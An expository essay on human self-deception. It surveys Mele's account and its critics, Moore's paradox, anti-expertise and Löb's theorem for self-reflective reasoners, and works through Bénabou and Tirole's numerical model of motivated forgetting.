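- Beth, who is twelve, has recently lost her father. She lingers over photographs in which she is the centre of his attention, because the ones that show him with her brothers are painful to look at.
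- Betty works for a politician and hopes that the rumours of his sexism are false. She searches his voting record and questions colleagues in her own campaign office, but overlooks more obvious evidence.

Mele has to explain how a wish could cause someone to misread a referee's report, since misreading one isn't pleasant in itself the way looking at a happy photograph is. He points to habits of thought that don't depend on wishes, such as giving too much weight to vivid information and looking for evidence in favour of an idea when testing it. A wish can trigger these habits by making the welcome evidence more vivid, or by causing someone to ask "Does Roz love me?" rather than "Is Roz indifferent to me?"

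Mele supports this with an experiment that Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article that linked caffeine to a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the link than women who consumed little, and less convinced than the men. Among the men, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones.

The women who drank a lot of coffee were probably less convinced by the article because it threatened them, not because they had noticed that coffee did them no harm. When Kunda described the dangers as fairly minor, heavy drinkers were just as convinced as light ones, and it is hard to see why their experience would count against a serious danger but not a small one. Nothing in the results suggests that these women first accepted the article and then talked themselves out of it.

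Davidson thought a self-deceiver must recognize that her evidence supports the unwelcome conclusion, because otherwise she would have no motive to handle it unfairly. Mele replies that evidence can be threatening even to someone who hasn't judged it stronger than the evidence on the other side. For example, Ellen can find an email alarming before she has worked out what it implies.

Mele's latest list of conditions, applied to Ellen, says that she is self-deceived in coming to believe that she is doing well if:

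1. Her belief is false.
2. Her wishes or feelings bias how she treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes her belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has supports the conclusion that she is failing more strongly than the conclusion that she is doing well.
5. She consciously believes that there is a significant chance she is failing.
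6. Her belief is the result of "reflective, critical reasoning", and she is wrong to think that this reasoning was properly directed.

Mele claims only that meeting all six conditions is enough for self-deception. He doesn't think every self-deceiver must meet them all. He added the fifth in response to critics who think self-deception always involves tension. The sixth comes from Dion Scott-Kakures, who raised the case of a hungry cat that hears a noise, takes it for food being shaken into a bowl and runs to the kitchen. The cat's hunger has biased its perception, but few people would call it self-deceived.

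The fourth condition is hard to apply to Ellen because she has avoided the best evidence, her marks. Mele does not insist on this condition. He would call Betty self-deceived even if the evidence she had gathered favoured her candidate, because better evidence was easily available. The definition given at the outset requires a belief held against the evidence one *has*, so Ellen meets it only if the subject line, the teacher who keeps pursuing her and her own memory of the tests are enough evidence against her belief. They probably are. If they weren't, she would be closer to Burke, who stayed away from the doctor because he didn't want to find out.

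### Is suspicion enough?

Mele attributes Ellen's dread to her suspicion that she is failing. He points out elsewhere that "I believe that p, but I may be mistaken" makes perfect sense. Amélie Rorty invented a cancer specialist, Dr. Androvna, who says she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that suggest she is about to leave. Some philosophers conclude that Androvna secretly believes she is dying. Mele answers that she may believe she is well but also believe there is a significant chance she isn't, which is reason enough to make a will.

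Robert Audi, Eric Funkhouser and others reply that this doesn't account for some cases, where a person's behaviour conflicts too sharply with her words. If everything she does except what she says suggests that she knows the truth, they argue, we should say that she knows it. They add that someone who wholeheartedly holds the false belief is deluded rather than self-deceived. Some of Mele's defenders respond that a person who knows the truth and avoids thinking about it isn't deceived, and is only trying to escape from reality.

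The two sides are partly arguing about what the word means. But suspicion often makes people look for evidence, as when someone who suspects that she left the stove on goes back to check. Ellen could settle her doubts by opening an email, but she doesn't, so Mele also has to explain why Ellen's suspicion makes her avoid the evidence.

### What it would cost her to be wrong

His explanation draws on a theory from the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. They think people who test an idea in everyday life mainly try to avoid serious mistakes. How serious a mistake is depends on what the person cares about, and it determines how much confidence she needs before she accepts or rejects the idea. She doesn't have to calculate any of this. A strong aversion to one mistake can affect what she notices and when she stops looking.

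If Ellen wrongly concludes that she is failing, she will feel stupid and ashamed immediately, whereas the harm from wrongly concluding that she is doing well comes later. She might therefore believe she is doing well once her credence in it reached, say, 0.6, but refuse to believe she is failing until her credence in failure reached 0.95 (both numbers are invented). Evidence that made failure 80 per cent likely would not convince her. She would keep the question open, and a few encouraging signs could then persuade her that she is doing well.

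This gives Mele an answer to the selectivity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and wants it not to come from exploited farmers. No other chocolate gives him the same pleasure, so he demands a lot of evidence before he will believe that it does. If Josh worked for an organization that promotes fair trade, he might have the same desire just as strongly, but he would lose credibility if he were wrong, so he would take the bad evidence more seriously. Similarly, Ellen might open the email if she knew it offered free tutoring to anyone who replied by Friday.

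Bermúdez objects that someone can meet all these conditions and still not deceive herself. Two students might care equally about their grades and have just as much to lose, yet only one avoids the results. Mele and Funkhouser reply that nobody has a complete theory of how people form beliefs, so we shouldn't expect to explain every case completely. This is reasonable, and the intentional accounts don't explain every case either. A more serious danger is that we might conclude that Ellen had a lot to lose from the truth just because she didn't look. The theory explains something only if we can measure what she had to lose in another way, as Kunda did when she changed the size of the threat.

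The theory also seems to make the wrong prediction about Ellen's email. It considers both the cost of each mistake and the cost of information, which Trope and Liberman define as the resources and effort needed to get it. People should go on testing for longer when information is easy to get. Ellen's results are a click away, so she should look at them. To explain why she doesn't, we have to add that reading them would hurt.

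Federico Lauria and his colleagues start from this kind of feeling. They propose that self-deception depends on how distressing and how ambiguous the evidence is, and on how well the person thinks she can cope with what it may show. This explains Ellen's behavior better than error costs alone. A student who thought she could still catch up would have less to dread, and the person worried about the stove can turn it off.

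Error costs also help explain why some people deceive themselves into believing something they *don't* want to be true, such as the jealous husband who believes his wife is having an affair. If he would rather accuse her wrongly than be made a fool of, he will need less evidence to believe she is guilty than to believe she is innocent. David Pears suggested that the husband's motive is instead to keep rivals away, which the belief helps him do by keeping him watchful. Dana Nelkin thinks all self-deceivers want to *have* the belief, whether or not they want it to be true. Someone might want to believe she left the stove on, for example, because then she will go back and make sure it is off. Error costs give the simplest explanation, but they leave out the jealousy, which may itself make innocent events look suspicious.

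### Has she deceived herself or made a mistake?

Krstić objects that Mele has left the deception out of self-deception. Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk when they weren't, and said he had deceived him without meaning to. Krstić thinks Mele only misled his son by mistake, like someone who sincerely says Sydney is the capital of Australia. He thinks Sid makes the same kind of mistake about Roz, because Sid misreads the evidence while trying to get it right.

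Krstić himself proposes that behaviour is deceptive when its *function* is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. Someone is self-deceived if her behaviour has this function and helps to mislead her. This would explain why Ellen's error is no accident, and it avoids the paradoxes because she need not intend to deceive.

It is hard to say what function Ellen's behaviour serves. She may rush away from her teacher because this keeps her from learning the truth, or because it spares her an unpleasant conversation, in which case her false belief is a side effect. Krstić expects some readers to say that Mele's theory explains people like Sid, whatever we call them. He answers that the theory of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, also explained a great deal. But chemists abandoned phlogiston for a theory that explained burning better, and it isn't clear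 that functions explain Ellen's behaviour better than biases do.

### Perhaps she does not believe it

In all these accounts, Ellen believes she is doing well, but Audi denies this. On his view, a self-deceiver unconsciously knows the truth and has no contrary belief, but sincerely *avows* the falsehood. Ellen knows she is failing, so she dreads her results and avoids them. She isn't lying when she says she is doing well, but her statement has little connection with anything else in her mind.

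Van Leeuwen objects that self-deceivers often do more than talk. The business woman took out a loan because she expected profits, and it is hard to see how a mere avowal could have led her to borrow. Ellen is an easier case for Audi because, in the story, she only *says* she is doing well and acts calm. If she signed up for advanced biology next year, her case would be as hard for him as the business woman's.

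Gendler (2007), in *Self-Deception as Pretense*, proposes a state that can guide more of a person's behaviour. On her view, a typical self-deceiver imagines or fantasizes that something is true, often while believing that it is false. The fantasy feels like a belief and motivates many of the same actions. So Ellen could spend the term imagining that she is a good biology student, and even sign up for the advanced course, while believing that she is failing.

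Doggett, in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, replies with the example of Bob, a six-year-old who spends all day pretending to be a troll. He talks like a troll, and when he thinks about food he thinks of rotting flesh. His fantasy is vivid and guides nearly everything he does, but he isn't irrational. If self-deceivers are doing what Bob does, Gendler still has to explain what is wrong with them.

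Doggett finds a possible answer in one of her footnotes. Bob knows he doesn't believe he is a troll, but a self-deceiver who considered her state of mind only casually would probably mistake her fantasy for a belief.

Funkhouser's *Do the self-deceived get what they want?* (2005) centres on this mistake. He thinks self-deceivers want to believe something, fail, and end up with a false belief about what they believe. Jordi Fernández has a similar view. On this account, Ellen believes she is failing and also believes that she *believes* she is doing well. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, because one is about her grades and the other about her mind, so the static paradox disappears. Her belief about her grades makes her hurry away from the teacher, and her belief about her mind makes her say that all is well. This is the same error Yudkowsky thought he had found in the woman who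 said she believed in God.

Mele and Lynch object that if Ellen believes she is failing, nobody has deceived her about her grades. That is true, but she is still wrong about herself despite good evidence to the contrary, since confident students don't run away from their teachers. If a desire keeps her from accepting that evidence, she is self-deceived about her own mind. Funkhouser's account is weaker on selectivity, because it doesn't explain why Ellen's desire to believe she is doing well has misled her when other desires haven't.

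These accounts all assume that the question of what Ellen believes has a definite answer. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that such questions sometimes don't. People who fully believe something are disposed to say it, act on it and feel accordingly, and someone with only some of these dispositions is in a state he calls "in-between believing". José Eduardo Porcher has applied this idea to self-deception. Ellen talks like someone who believes she is doing well and feels like someone who doesn't, and on this view nothing further in her mind would settle what she believes. This may describe her accurately, but it doesn't explain how she came to be in this state.

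In 2019, Chan and Rowbottom suggested a simpler account, in which a self-deceiver's credence goes up and down. Ellen might have a credence of 0.8 at breakfast that she is doing well. The teacher's email lowers it to 0.3, and she feels a rush of dread. The dread reminds her how much she wants to pass, so she thinks about the questions she found easy, and by lunchtime her credence is back to 0.7. Her credences in success and failure are never both above one half, so she never believes both. This also explains why her dread comes in flashes, which is hard to explain if she steadily believes she is failing.

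An experiment could help to decide between these accounts. Suppose Ellen had to choose next year's courses tonight, in private, and would lose a large deposit if she chose advanced biology and then failed this year's class. On Mele's account, she would probably choose advanced biology and feel nervous about it. On Funkhouser's, she would probably choose something else and give a reason that had nothing to do with her grades. (Psychologists have looked for hidden beliefs in the laboratory by other means, including cold water and recorded voices.)

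The story fits either kind of student, and there are probably some of each. The student who chose advanced biology would be wrong about how she came to her belief, because she would think she had weighed the evidence fairly. The other student would be wrong about what she believed.

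## The reasoner who knows its own beliefs: what logic rules out

Ellen's self-model would be wrong somewhere whichever option she chose. To see whether she could have kept her comfortable belief without that mistake, we can imagine a classmate, Nora, who has the same poor marks and the same wish to pass but always knows what she believes, how strongly and why.

Nora seems unable to deceive herself as Ellen does, though the argument for this depends on several unstated assumptions. If she believed she was passing only because the thought comforted her, she would know that this was her only reason and that it is no evidence about her marks. Philosophers and logicians have studied the parts of this argument separately, mostly in puzzles unrelated to self-deception, and their results show how much Nora has to know about herself for the argument to work.

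### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to say, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The sentence could be true, since people forget things. A friend could say the same about Moore without sounding odd, and Moore could say it about what he used to believe, but he can't sensibly believe it about himself now.

Let p be "I am passing biology", and suppose that Nora believes "p, and I do not believe p".

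1. She believes p, and she believes that she does not believe p. (Someone who believes two things joined by "and" believes each of them.)
2. Nora notices what she believes. Since she believes p, she also believes that she believes p.
3. So she believes that she believes p, and believes that she does not.
4. These two beliefs contradict each other, so Nora is inconsistent.

A consistent reasoner who notices her own beliefs therefore cannot believe Moore's sentence. Step 2 is essential. John N. Williams observed that believing the sentence guarantees error, because believing its first half makes its second half false. But de Almeida (2001) objects in *What Moore's Paradox Is About* that someone who hadn't noticed she was refuting herself would be mistaken but not irrational.

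The sentence "p, and I believe not-p" is harder to rule out. If p is now "I am failing", a self-deceiver could confess, "I am failing, but I believe I am passing." Suppose Nora believes this. She believes she is failing, so she believes that she believes it. She also believes that she believes she is passing. So she believes that her own beliefs are inconsistent. Many sensible people believe this about themselves, and it is embarrassing but not a contradiction.

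De Almeida imagines a patient whose psychoanalyst is an excellent judge of both the patient's life and mind. The psychoanalyst says, "Your father loves you, but you believe he doesn't." The patient seems to have good evidence for both claims.

To rule out the confession, we also have to assume that Nora never imagines beliefs she doesn't have. If she believes that she believes she is passing, then she does believe she is passing. The confession would then give her two contradictory beliefs about her marks, which a consistent reasoner can't have. On Funkhouser's account of self-deception, Ellen doesn't meet this condition, and her mistake about her own mind keeps her beliefs about biology consistent.

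The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a claim a "blindspot" for a person if it may be true but that person cannot rationally believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the charge that a person is making a specific error is a blindspot for that person. For example, Nora's teacher may have evidence that Nora wrongly believes she is passing. If that evidence convinces Nora that she is failing, she no longer believes she is passing, so the charge is no longer true.

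It is easier to admit that some of your beliefs are wrong without saying which. In 1952 the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface of a textbook for the mistakes in it, although he presumably believed each thing he had written. Nora can likewise believe that some of her opinions are flattering mistakes, but she can't identify a particular opinion as a mistake and still believe it.

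### Believing that one gets things backwards

Moore's sentences are about outright belief. Nora might hold a weaker attitude, such as a high credence that she is passing, while admitting that she usually gets this subject wrong. Philosophers call someone whose opinions on a topic are reliably wrong an *anti-expert*. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) proved limits on how far a person can reasonably consider herself an anti-expert.

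A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Let A be the claim "I am passing exactly when my credence that I am passing is below 1/2." Suppose Nora knows her credence is x.

- If x is below 1/2, then A is true if she is passing and false if she isn't. Her credence in A must be x.
- If x is 1/2 or more, then A is true if she is failing and false if she isn't. Her credence in A must be 1 − x.

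If Nora's credence that she is passing is 0.9, her credence in A is 0.1. If it is 0.7 or 0.3, her credence in A is 0.3. Her credence in A is highest, at 0.5, when she thinks passing and failing equally likely. So she can never think it more likely than not that she is an anti-expert about her marks. But if her teacher knows that Nora's credence that she is passing is 0.9, and is 95 per cent sure that she is failing, the teacher's credence in A is 0.95.

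Even modest self-criticism runs into this problem. Someone who is more than 99 per cent sure of a claim, and knows it, cannot coherently think there is a 5 per cent chance that she is this confident and wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains, she would then have to give the claim at least a 5 per cent chance of being false, when her confidence in it leaves less than 1 per cent.

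Egan and Elga describe a geologist, Professor X, who concludes from Professor Z's record that Z is an anti-expert about geology, someone whose beliefs on the subject are highly inaccurate. She then learns that she is Professor Z. They think she should change her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past errors are evidence that her present views are wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves her without a reason to change, because thinking only that she *was* an anti-expert doesn't count against what she believes now, while thinking that she still is one makes her incoherent. This is a gap in the account of how people correct themselves, since someone in the middle of a correction has to think, at least briefly, that her present belief is too strong. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to go on holding a belief she thinks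 is too strong.

Some philosophers think that evidence could force a person to stay in that position. In an example from Earl Conee, which Raleigh discusses in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, a neurologist has watched a device make many people believe that their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in that state. Then someone puts the device on the neurologist.

Conee recommends that the neurologist suspend judgement. But if she knows that she doesn't believe her brain is in the state, she can infer that it is, so to keep suspending judgement she would have to refuse to draw this obvious conclusion. Sorensen thinks she should instead refuse to believe that the device works on her, however strong the evidence.

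Raleigh answers that some cases need no device. One example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind, including that thought. Anyone who believes it has a false belief, and can work that out without any evidence. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational for thinking of themselves as anti-experts.

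In the hard cases, what the person believes affects whether the belief is true, so she has no stable opinion to hold. Nora's case is different because her marks are in her teacher's book whatever she thinks about them. She can stop being wrong just by believing that she is failing.

But nothing so far requires her to believe that she is an anti-expert. She could have a credence of 0.9 that she is passing, know that she has this credence, and coherently give only a 0.1 chance to being an anti-expert. To give her a reason to change her mind, we have to consider why she believes she is passing.

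### Where the belief came from

Suppose Nora's other evidence, such as her teacher's manner and her memory of the tests, supports a credence of 0.2 that she is passing. Her actual credence is 0.8, and she knows that the difference comes entirely from her wish to pass.

As with the library of persuasive books, her confidence is a sign that she is doing well only to the extent that she would be more likely to feel it if she were passing than if she were failing.

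A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. If her wish would have made her confident whether or not the claim was true, her chance of being confident is the same in both cases, say 0.95, and the odds remain 1 to 4. Her confidence is then no evidence for the claim, and her credence should go back to 0.2.

If she were twice as likely to feel confident when passing as when failing, the odds would rise to 2 to 4, a credence of about 0.33. To justify 0.8, she would have to be sixteen times as likely.

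Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *debunking*. It also shows that the man who became a Zoroastrian would not have converted if he had reasoned coherently and kept in mind how the AI wrote his book.

Philosophers disagree about which beliefs debunking undermines. Schechter considers someone who learns that one of her beliefs partly depends on something irrelevant to its truth. He reports that Elga defends a view very different from the intuitive one that she should become less confident. An irrelevant cause clearly does not undermine a belief by itself. Nora may have signed up for biology because she liked the teacher's voice, but that does not make what she has learned there less credible. Her belief that she is passing is undermined because only her wish supports it *now*.

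Christensen (2007) shows in *Epistemic Self-Respect* how a belief of this kind makes a person incoherent even if she isn't certain what she believes. He imagines planning a walk around London and suspecting that he is too optimistic about the weather. His credence that it will be sunny is 0.8, and he is 0.9 sure that this is his credence. But he thinks that if his credence is 0.8, the probability of sun is only 0.6.

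To be coherent, his credence in sun must be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The 0.1 probability he gives to being wrong about his own credence can add at most 0.1, so his credence in sun should be between 0.54 and 0.64. It is 0.8, so he has not corrected for his optimism as he thinks he should.

Nora thinks that a credence of 0.8 in passing should be corrected to 0.2. If she is as sure of her own credence as Christensen is of his, then by the same calculation her credence must be between 0.18 and 0.28.

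### How well she has to know herself

So far, Nora has had nearly perfect access to her beliefs, and probably no one could have perfect access. Timothy Williamson points out that credences shade into one another, so someone with a credence of 0.2000000001 could hardly tell that it wasn't 0.2. Christensen adds that even a reasoner whose introspection never failed would need evidence of that, and no evidence would justify absolute certainty about it.

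Christensen also gives an example in which a reasonable person distrusts a credence he may have. Suppose reputable psychologists tell this person that, like millions of others, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should take this seriously, but he should also think that if he does have that credence, his chance of being the Messiah is less than one in a million. So it isn't always irrational to think that a credence you may have would be too high. In the version Christensen considers harmless, the person thinks it very unlikely that he has the credence he distrusts, and he doesn't have it.

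By the same calculation, Nora could coherently keep her comfortable belief if she were unsure enough of her own credence. If she were only 0.2 sure that it was about 0.8, any credence between 0.04 and 0.84 would be coherent. She could then keep hers at 0.8 and still think that 0.8 would be much too high. So it might help a self-deceiver never to ask herself how confident she is.

The argument also assumes that Nora is coherent, which people often aren't. Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, observes that most people overrate their own friendliness, leadership and driving. When they learn about this bias, they should lower their opinion of themselves, but they don't. Elga suggests that they can ease the tension by wavering between two states of belief, one of which takes the bias into account.

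This resembles Chan and Rowbottom's account of Ellen, whose credence rises and falls during the day. The derivations above don't rule it out, because they concern what a person believes at one moment. Someone who wavers could be coherent at breakfast and again at lunch. But if her credence rose without new evidence, she would have to lose sight of what she knew at breakfast about the effect of her wishes, which Nora never does.

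The hardest assumption for a real person to meet is that she knows the causes of her beliefs. She might know by introspection that she believes she is passing, but she can't observe a wish lowering the amount of evidence she demands. In Kunda's experiment, the women who drank a lot of coffee probably thought they had found weaknesses in the article. Someone like this knows what she believes and can give reasons for it. Her credence is 0.8, she thinks the evidence supports 0.8, and she sees nothing to correct. Her self-model has only one error, about how she came to find the evidence convincing, and that is enough for her to keep the belief.

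### Why she cannot certify herself

If Nora cannot observe what causes her beliefs, she might try to establish by reasoning alone that her way of forming them is sound. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 shows why this won't work in general. The theorem is about mathematical systems that can express claims about their own proofs, but the logician Raymond Smullyan later noticed that the same reasoning applies to people who think about their own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out this reasoning line by line.

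Suppose Nora believes whatever follows logically from her beliefs, notices what she believes, and knows both facts about herself. She can think about sentences that refer to themselves. She also trusts herself about a claim p, meaning she believes "If I believe p, then p is true." Let L be the sentence "If I believe L, then p is true."

1. Suppose Nora believed L. She would notice that she believed it, and she would then infer p from L. So if she believes L, she believes p.
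2. Nora can follow this reasoning herself. So she believes "If I believe L, then I believe p."
3. She trusts herself about p. So she believes "If I believe L, then p is true."
4. But this is just what L says. So she believes L.
5. She notices that she believes L. By step 3, she now believes p.

Nothing in these steps is evidence for p. If p is "I am passing biology", Nora believes she is passing only because she trusts that she wouldn't believe it falsely. If she also trusted herself about "I am failing biology", she would come to believe that too. If she trusted herself in this way about every proposition, she would believe them all.

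She can safely trust herself in this way only about claims she has already established by other means. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness (2013)* describes the same difficulty for an agent that reasons within a formal system. If the agent learns that the system contains a proof of some statement, it still can't conclude that the statement is true, so it can't even trust itself.

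Nora also cannot be certain that she is consistent. Believing "I do not believe this contradiction" is logically equivalent to believing "If I believe this contradiction, then it is true", because a contradiction is never true. If she believed either, then by Löb's theorem she would believe the contradiction. Ahrenbach uses this result to criticise the standard logics of belief, which describe reasoners who know their own beliefs and take their own consistency for granted. These logics lead to contradictions if the reasoners can also think about self-referential sentences. Nora's case against her comfortable belief still holds, because it requires her to be consistent but not to be sure that she is.

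Löb's theorem limits an honest reasoner as much as a self-deceived one, and it doesn't imply that Nora is unreliable. It applies only to a strict kind of trust. *Formalizing the presumption of independence (2022)* discusses methods of estimation that treat the existence of an argument for a claim as a reason to believe it, but not a guarantee. It suggests that the theorem doesn't seem to apply to these methods. People usually trust themselves in this looser way, as when someone remembers checking a sum and assumes it is probably right.

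Nora can also write down the mark she expects before each test and compare it with the mark she gets. This could easily show that she is too optimistic, though it would not prove that her reasoning is sound.

### What she can still get wrong

Even if Nora treats all her evidence fairly, that evidence may be a biased sample. For example, if she remembers good marks more readily than bad ones, she could correctly weigh everything she remembers and still be too optimistic. Debunking a belief assumes that the belief has no effect on the facts, which is false of beliefs that help to make themselves true.

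Nora can also be wrong about her goals, as Rebecca was about her move to California. Suppose Nora thinks she is studying biology because she wants to be a doctor, but her choices are actually aimed at pleasing her father. She can have that goal without believing she has it. Moore's paradox only rules out her believing "My goal is to please my father, and I don't believe it is."

If she knew that she believed she had a medical ambition only because the belief flattered her, the debunking argument would apply to that belief too. But she could know everything she believes and still not know what goals her choices serve.

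## The person who knows they forget bad news: a model with numbers

Nora could not keep her comfortable belief because she always knew where it had come from. Most people lose track of where their beliefs came from, and some of them know they do. Charles Darwin noticed that he forgot facts that went against his results more easily than facts that supported them, so for many years he followed a rule of writing down each unwelcome fact at once. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002) quote this rule in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* and build a mathematical model of someone with Darwin's problem. The model lets us calculate how much comfort a person can get from forgetting bad news when she knows she tends to forget it.

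### Why she would want to forget

People may want to think well of themselves because it is pleasant, or because believing in their own talent makes it easier to convince others. Bénabou and Tirole accept both reasons but concentrate on a third, that confidence can make up for weak willpower.

Suppose Ruth has finished a writing course and plans to spend the summer on a novel. At the end of the course, her tutor took aside half of the students, told each of them that their work had a serious weakness, and said nothing to the rest. The students he criticised have a 0.4 chance of getting a novel published, and the others have a 0.8 chance. Publication is worth 100 points to Ruth. Writing the novel will also cost her some effort, but she won't know how much until the summer, when she sees how tired her job leaves her. (All these numbers are invented.)

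Suppose the tutor criticised Ruth. In the spring, she thinks a 0.4 chance of 100 points is worth up to 40 points of effort. In the summer, the effort is immediate and the reward is still far away, so she counts the reward at only a fraction, β, of its value. If β is 0.6, the novel is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 points of effort to her. If writing it takes 30 points, she won't start, although in the spring she thought it was worth writing.

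She would start if she thought her chance of success was above 0.5, because 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. So in the spring she has a reason to make her later self more confident than the facts justify. But if she came to believe that her chance was 0.8, she would put up with as much as 48 points of effort for something she had calculated in the spring to be worth only 40.

Confidence sometimes weakens motivation. A student who only needs to pass an exam may work less if she thinks she is clever, and Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why some people dismiss their earlier good grades as luck. They point out that this makes their theory testable, since people who wanted confidence only because it felt good would want it just as much when it made them lazy.

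### What an empty memory is worth

Ruth can't decide to forget what her tutor said, but she can avoid the classmate who overheard it, reread the tutor's written praise of an early story, and collect reasons to think he has poor taste. In the model, such tactics change λ, the probability that she will remember bad news when she needs it. She may also lose something by using them, such as the classmate's friendship. Bénabou and Tirole count the news as forgotten if it doesn't come to mind, even if the memory still exists.

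Let λ be 0.2. In the model, people can lose memories but can't invent them, so if Ruth remembers criticism, her tutor did criticize her. If she remembers none, either there was none or she has forgotten it. She can't tell which, but she knows she tends to forget criticism.

Imagine a hundred students like her. Fifty had no bad news. Of the fifty who did, ten remember it and forty have forgotten. That leaves ninety students who remember nothing bad, and fifty of those ninety really had no bad news. In the notation of the model, q is the probability of having had no bad news, and r* is the credence that a fully self-aware person with an empty memory should give to this:

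r* = q ÷ (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.56

Before she searched her memory, Ruth's credence would have been 0.5, so finding nothing there has hardly reassured her.

If the tutor did criticise her, she now just barely believes something false, partly because she wanted to stay motivated. She escapes the static paradox by forgetting, as did the official who destroyed her records. Unlike the official, she still has a suspicion like Ellen's. She knows that she tends to forget bad news, so she gives a 0.44 chance to having had some.

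The average credence across all hundred students is exactly right. Ninety have a credence of 0.56 and the ten who remember the criticism have a credence of 0, so the average is 0.5. It would be the same for any λ, as long as everyone knew λ and reasoned correctly.

Even so, ninety of the hundred think they are better than average. Bénabou and Tirole mention a survey in which 94 per cent of college professors rated themselves above their average colleague, and argue that perfectly rational people could produce a result like this. The argument is sound, but when people forget this much, it explains only mild vanity. Ruth and the other eighty-nine put their chance of publication at 0.62, when the class average is 0.60.

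### Knowing only part of it

Ruth might take her empty memory at face value. Her credence that there was no bad news would then be 1. Or she might know that she forgets criticism but underestimate how often. Bénabou and Tirole represent this by multiplying the forgetting by a number π between 0 and 1:

credence = q ÷ (q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ))

If Ruth counts only a quarter of her forgetting, π is 0.25 and her credence is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

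| Share of the forgetting that students count (π) | Credence with an empty memory | Average credence in the class | Most effort they will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (1) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 37 |
| A quarter (0.25) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 44 |
| None (0) | 1 | 0.90 | 48 |

Only the fully self-aware class is right on average. The second class is far too optimistic, even though everyone in it would admit to forgetting criticism. So a person can benefit from her bias while knowing she has it, as long as she underestimates it. That is easy to do, because to measure the bias she would need to count the occasions she has forgotten.

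Bénabou and Tirole find complete naivety implausible, since someone who keeps avoiding bad news will probably notice the habit or hear about it from others. They report that their main results still hold under partial naivety as long as π stays above a threshold. Conlon reaches a related conclusion in a model of people who dwell on the experiences they most enjoy thinking about. This changes what they recall later, and how much it distorts their beliefs depends on whether they realise their recall has been affected.

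### The people who really had good news

If everyone in the class is fully self-aware, the fifty students whom the tutor did not criticise lose the most. If they could trust their memories, they would be sure that their chance of publication was 0.8 and would accept up to 48 points of effort. But like the forty who forgot, they remember no criticism, so they can't tell which group they are in and accept only 37. If the novel takes 45 points of effort, they give it up, and each loses 35 points, which is the 80 it was worth to them in the spring minus the 45 of effort. Bénabou and Tirole compare them to a child whose parents praise everything she does, so she can't tell when she has done well.

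Whether a habit of forgetting helps depends on how hard the work turns out to be. If the novel always takes 30 points of effort, the forty forgetful students gain 10 points each, because they now write a book that was worth writing, and nobody loses. If it always takes 45, the forgetful students still don't start, and the fifty with good news lose 35 points each to self-doubt. If every effort level between 0 and 50 is equally likely, the class gains about 1 point per student from forgetting and loses about 4 from self-doubt, before counting the effort of forgetting. Bénabou and Tirole prove that when all effort levels in such a range are equally likely, honesty is always better on average. Forgetting helps on average only if high effort levels are rare enough.

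Ruth may still choose to forget the criticism, because she makes that choice after hearing it. By then, forgetting helps her, and the harm would have come only if the tutor had said nothing. To avoid the harm, she would have to commit to remembering the news before she knew what it was, as Darwin did with his notebook.

She can also get stuck in a self-sustaining habit. Suppose her willpower is a little stronger (β = 0.75), forgetting is free, and the effort required is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 70 points. If she remembers the criticism, she would accept up to 30 points of effort, though the novel is still worth 40.

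If she has always been honest with herself, she will fully trust an empty memory and accept projects that cost up to 60. Forgetting the criticism would then lead her into too many projects that cost more than 40, so she does better to remember it. But if she has always forgotten criticism, she learns nothing from an empty memory, so her credence stays at 0.5 and she accepts only projects that cost up to 45. Most of the extra projects she takes on are then worth doing, so she does better to forget.

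Two people with the same talent and willpower could therefore have opposite habits, and each would have good reason to continue. In a third possible case, Ruth remembers criticism exactly half the time and gains nothing by changing. Bénabou and Tirole call the bad cases "self-traps" and suggest that a friend or therapist can help someone out of one, for example by bringing up an incident she would rather not think about.

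### Optimism for its own sake

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest on average, taking into account both the pleasure of looking forward to things and the bad decisions that come from false hopes. Investors in their model overestimate the return on what they buy, and they like assets with a small chance of a very large gain.

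Their main point is that a little optimism does little harm. Suppose Ruth has perfect willpower, her true chance of publication is 0.4, and the novel is equally likely to take any amount of effort between 0 and 50 points. She should accept up to 40 points of effort. If she believes her chance is 0.45, she will also write the novel when it takes between 40 and 45. This happens one time in ten and loses her 2.5 points on average, so the optimism loses her 0.25 points overall. If she believes her chance is 0.5, she makes a mistake one time in five and loses 5 points on average, or 1 point overall. Doubling her bias roughly doubles the pleasure of looking forward but quadruples the harm, so for a small enough bias, the pleasure will typically be larger.

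This version of Ruth never asks why she is so hopeful. If she knew that she had raised her credence from 0.4 to 0.45 because it felt better, she would have the same reason as Nora to lower it again. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents act on their beliefs without questioning how they formed them. Bénabou and Tirole's model is therefore more informative about self-deception in people who understand themselves, although it makes such self-deception look weak.

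### One month after an intelligence test

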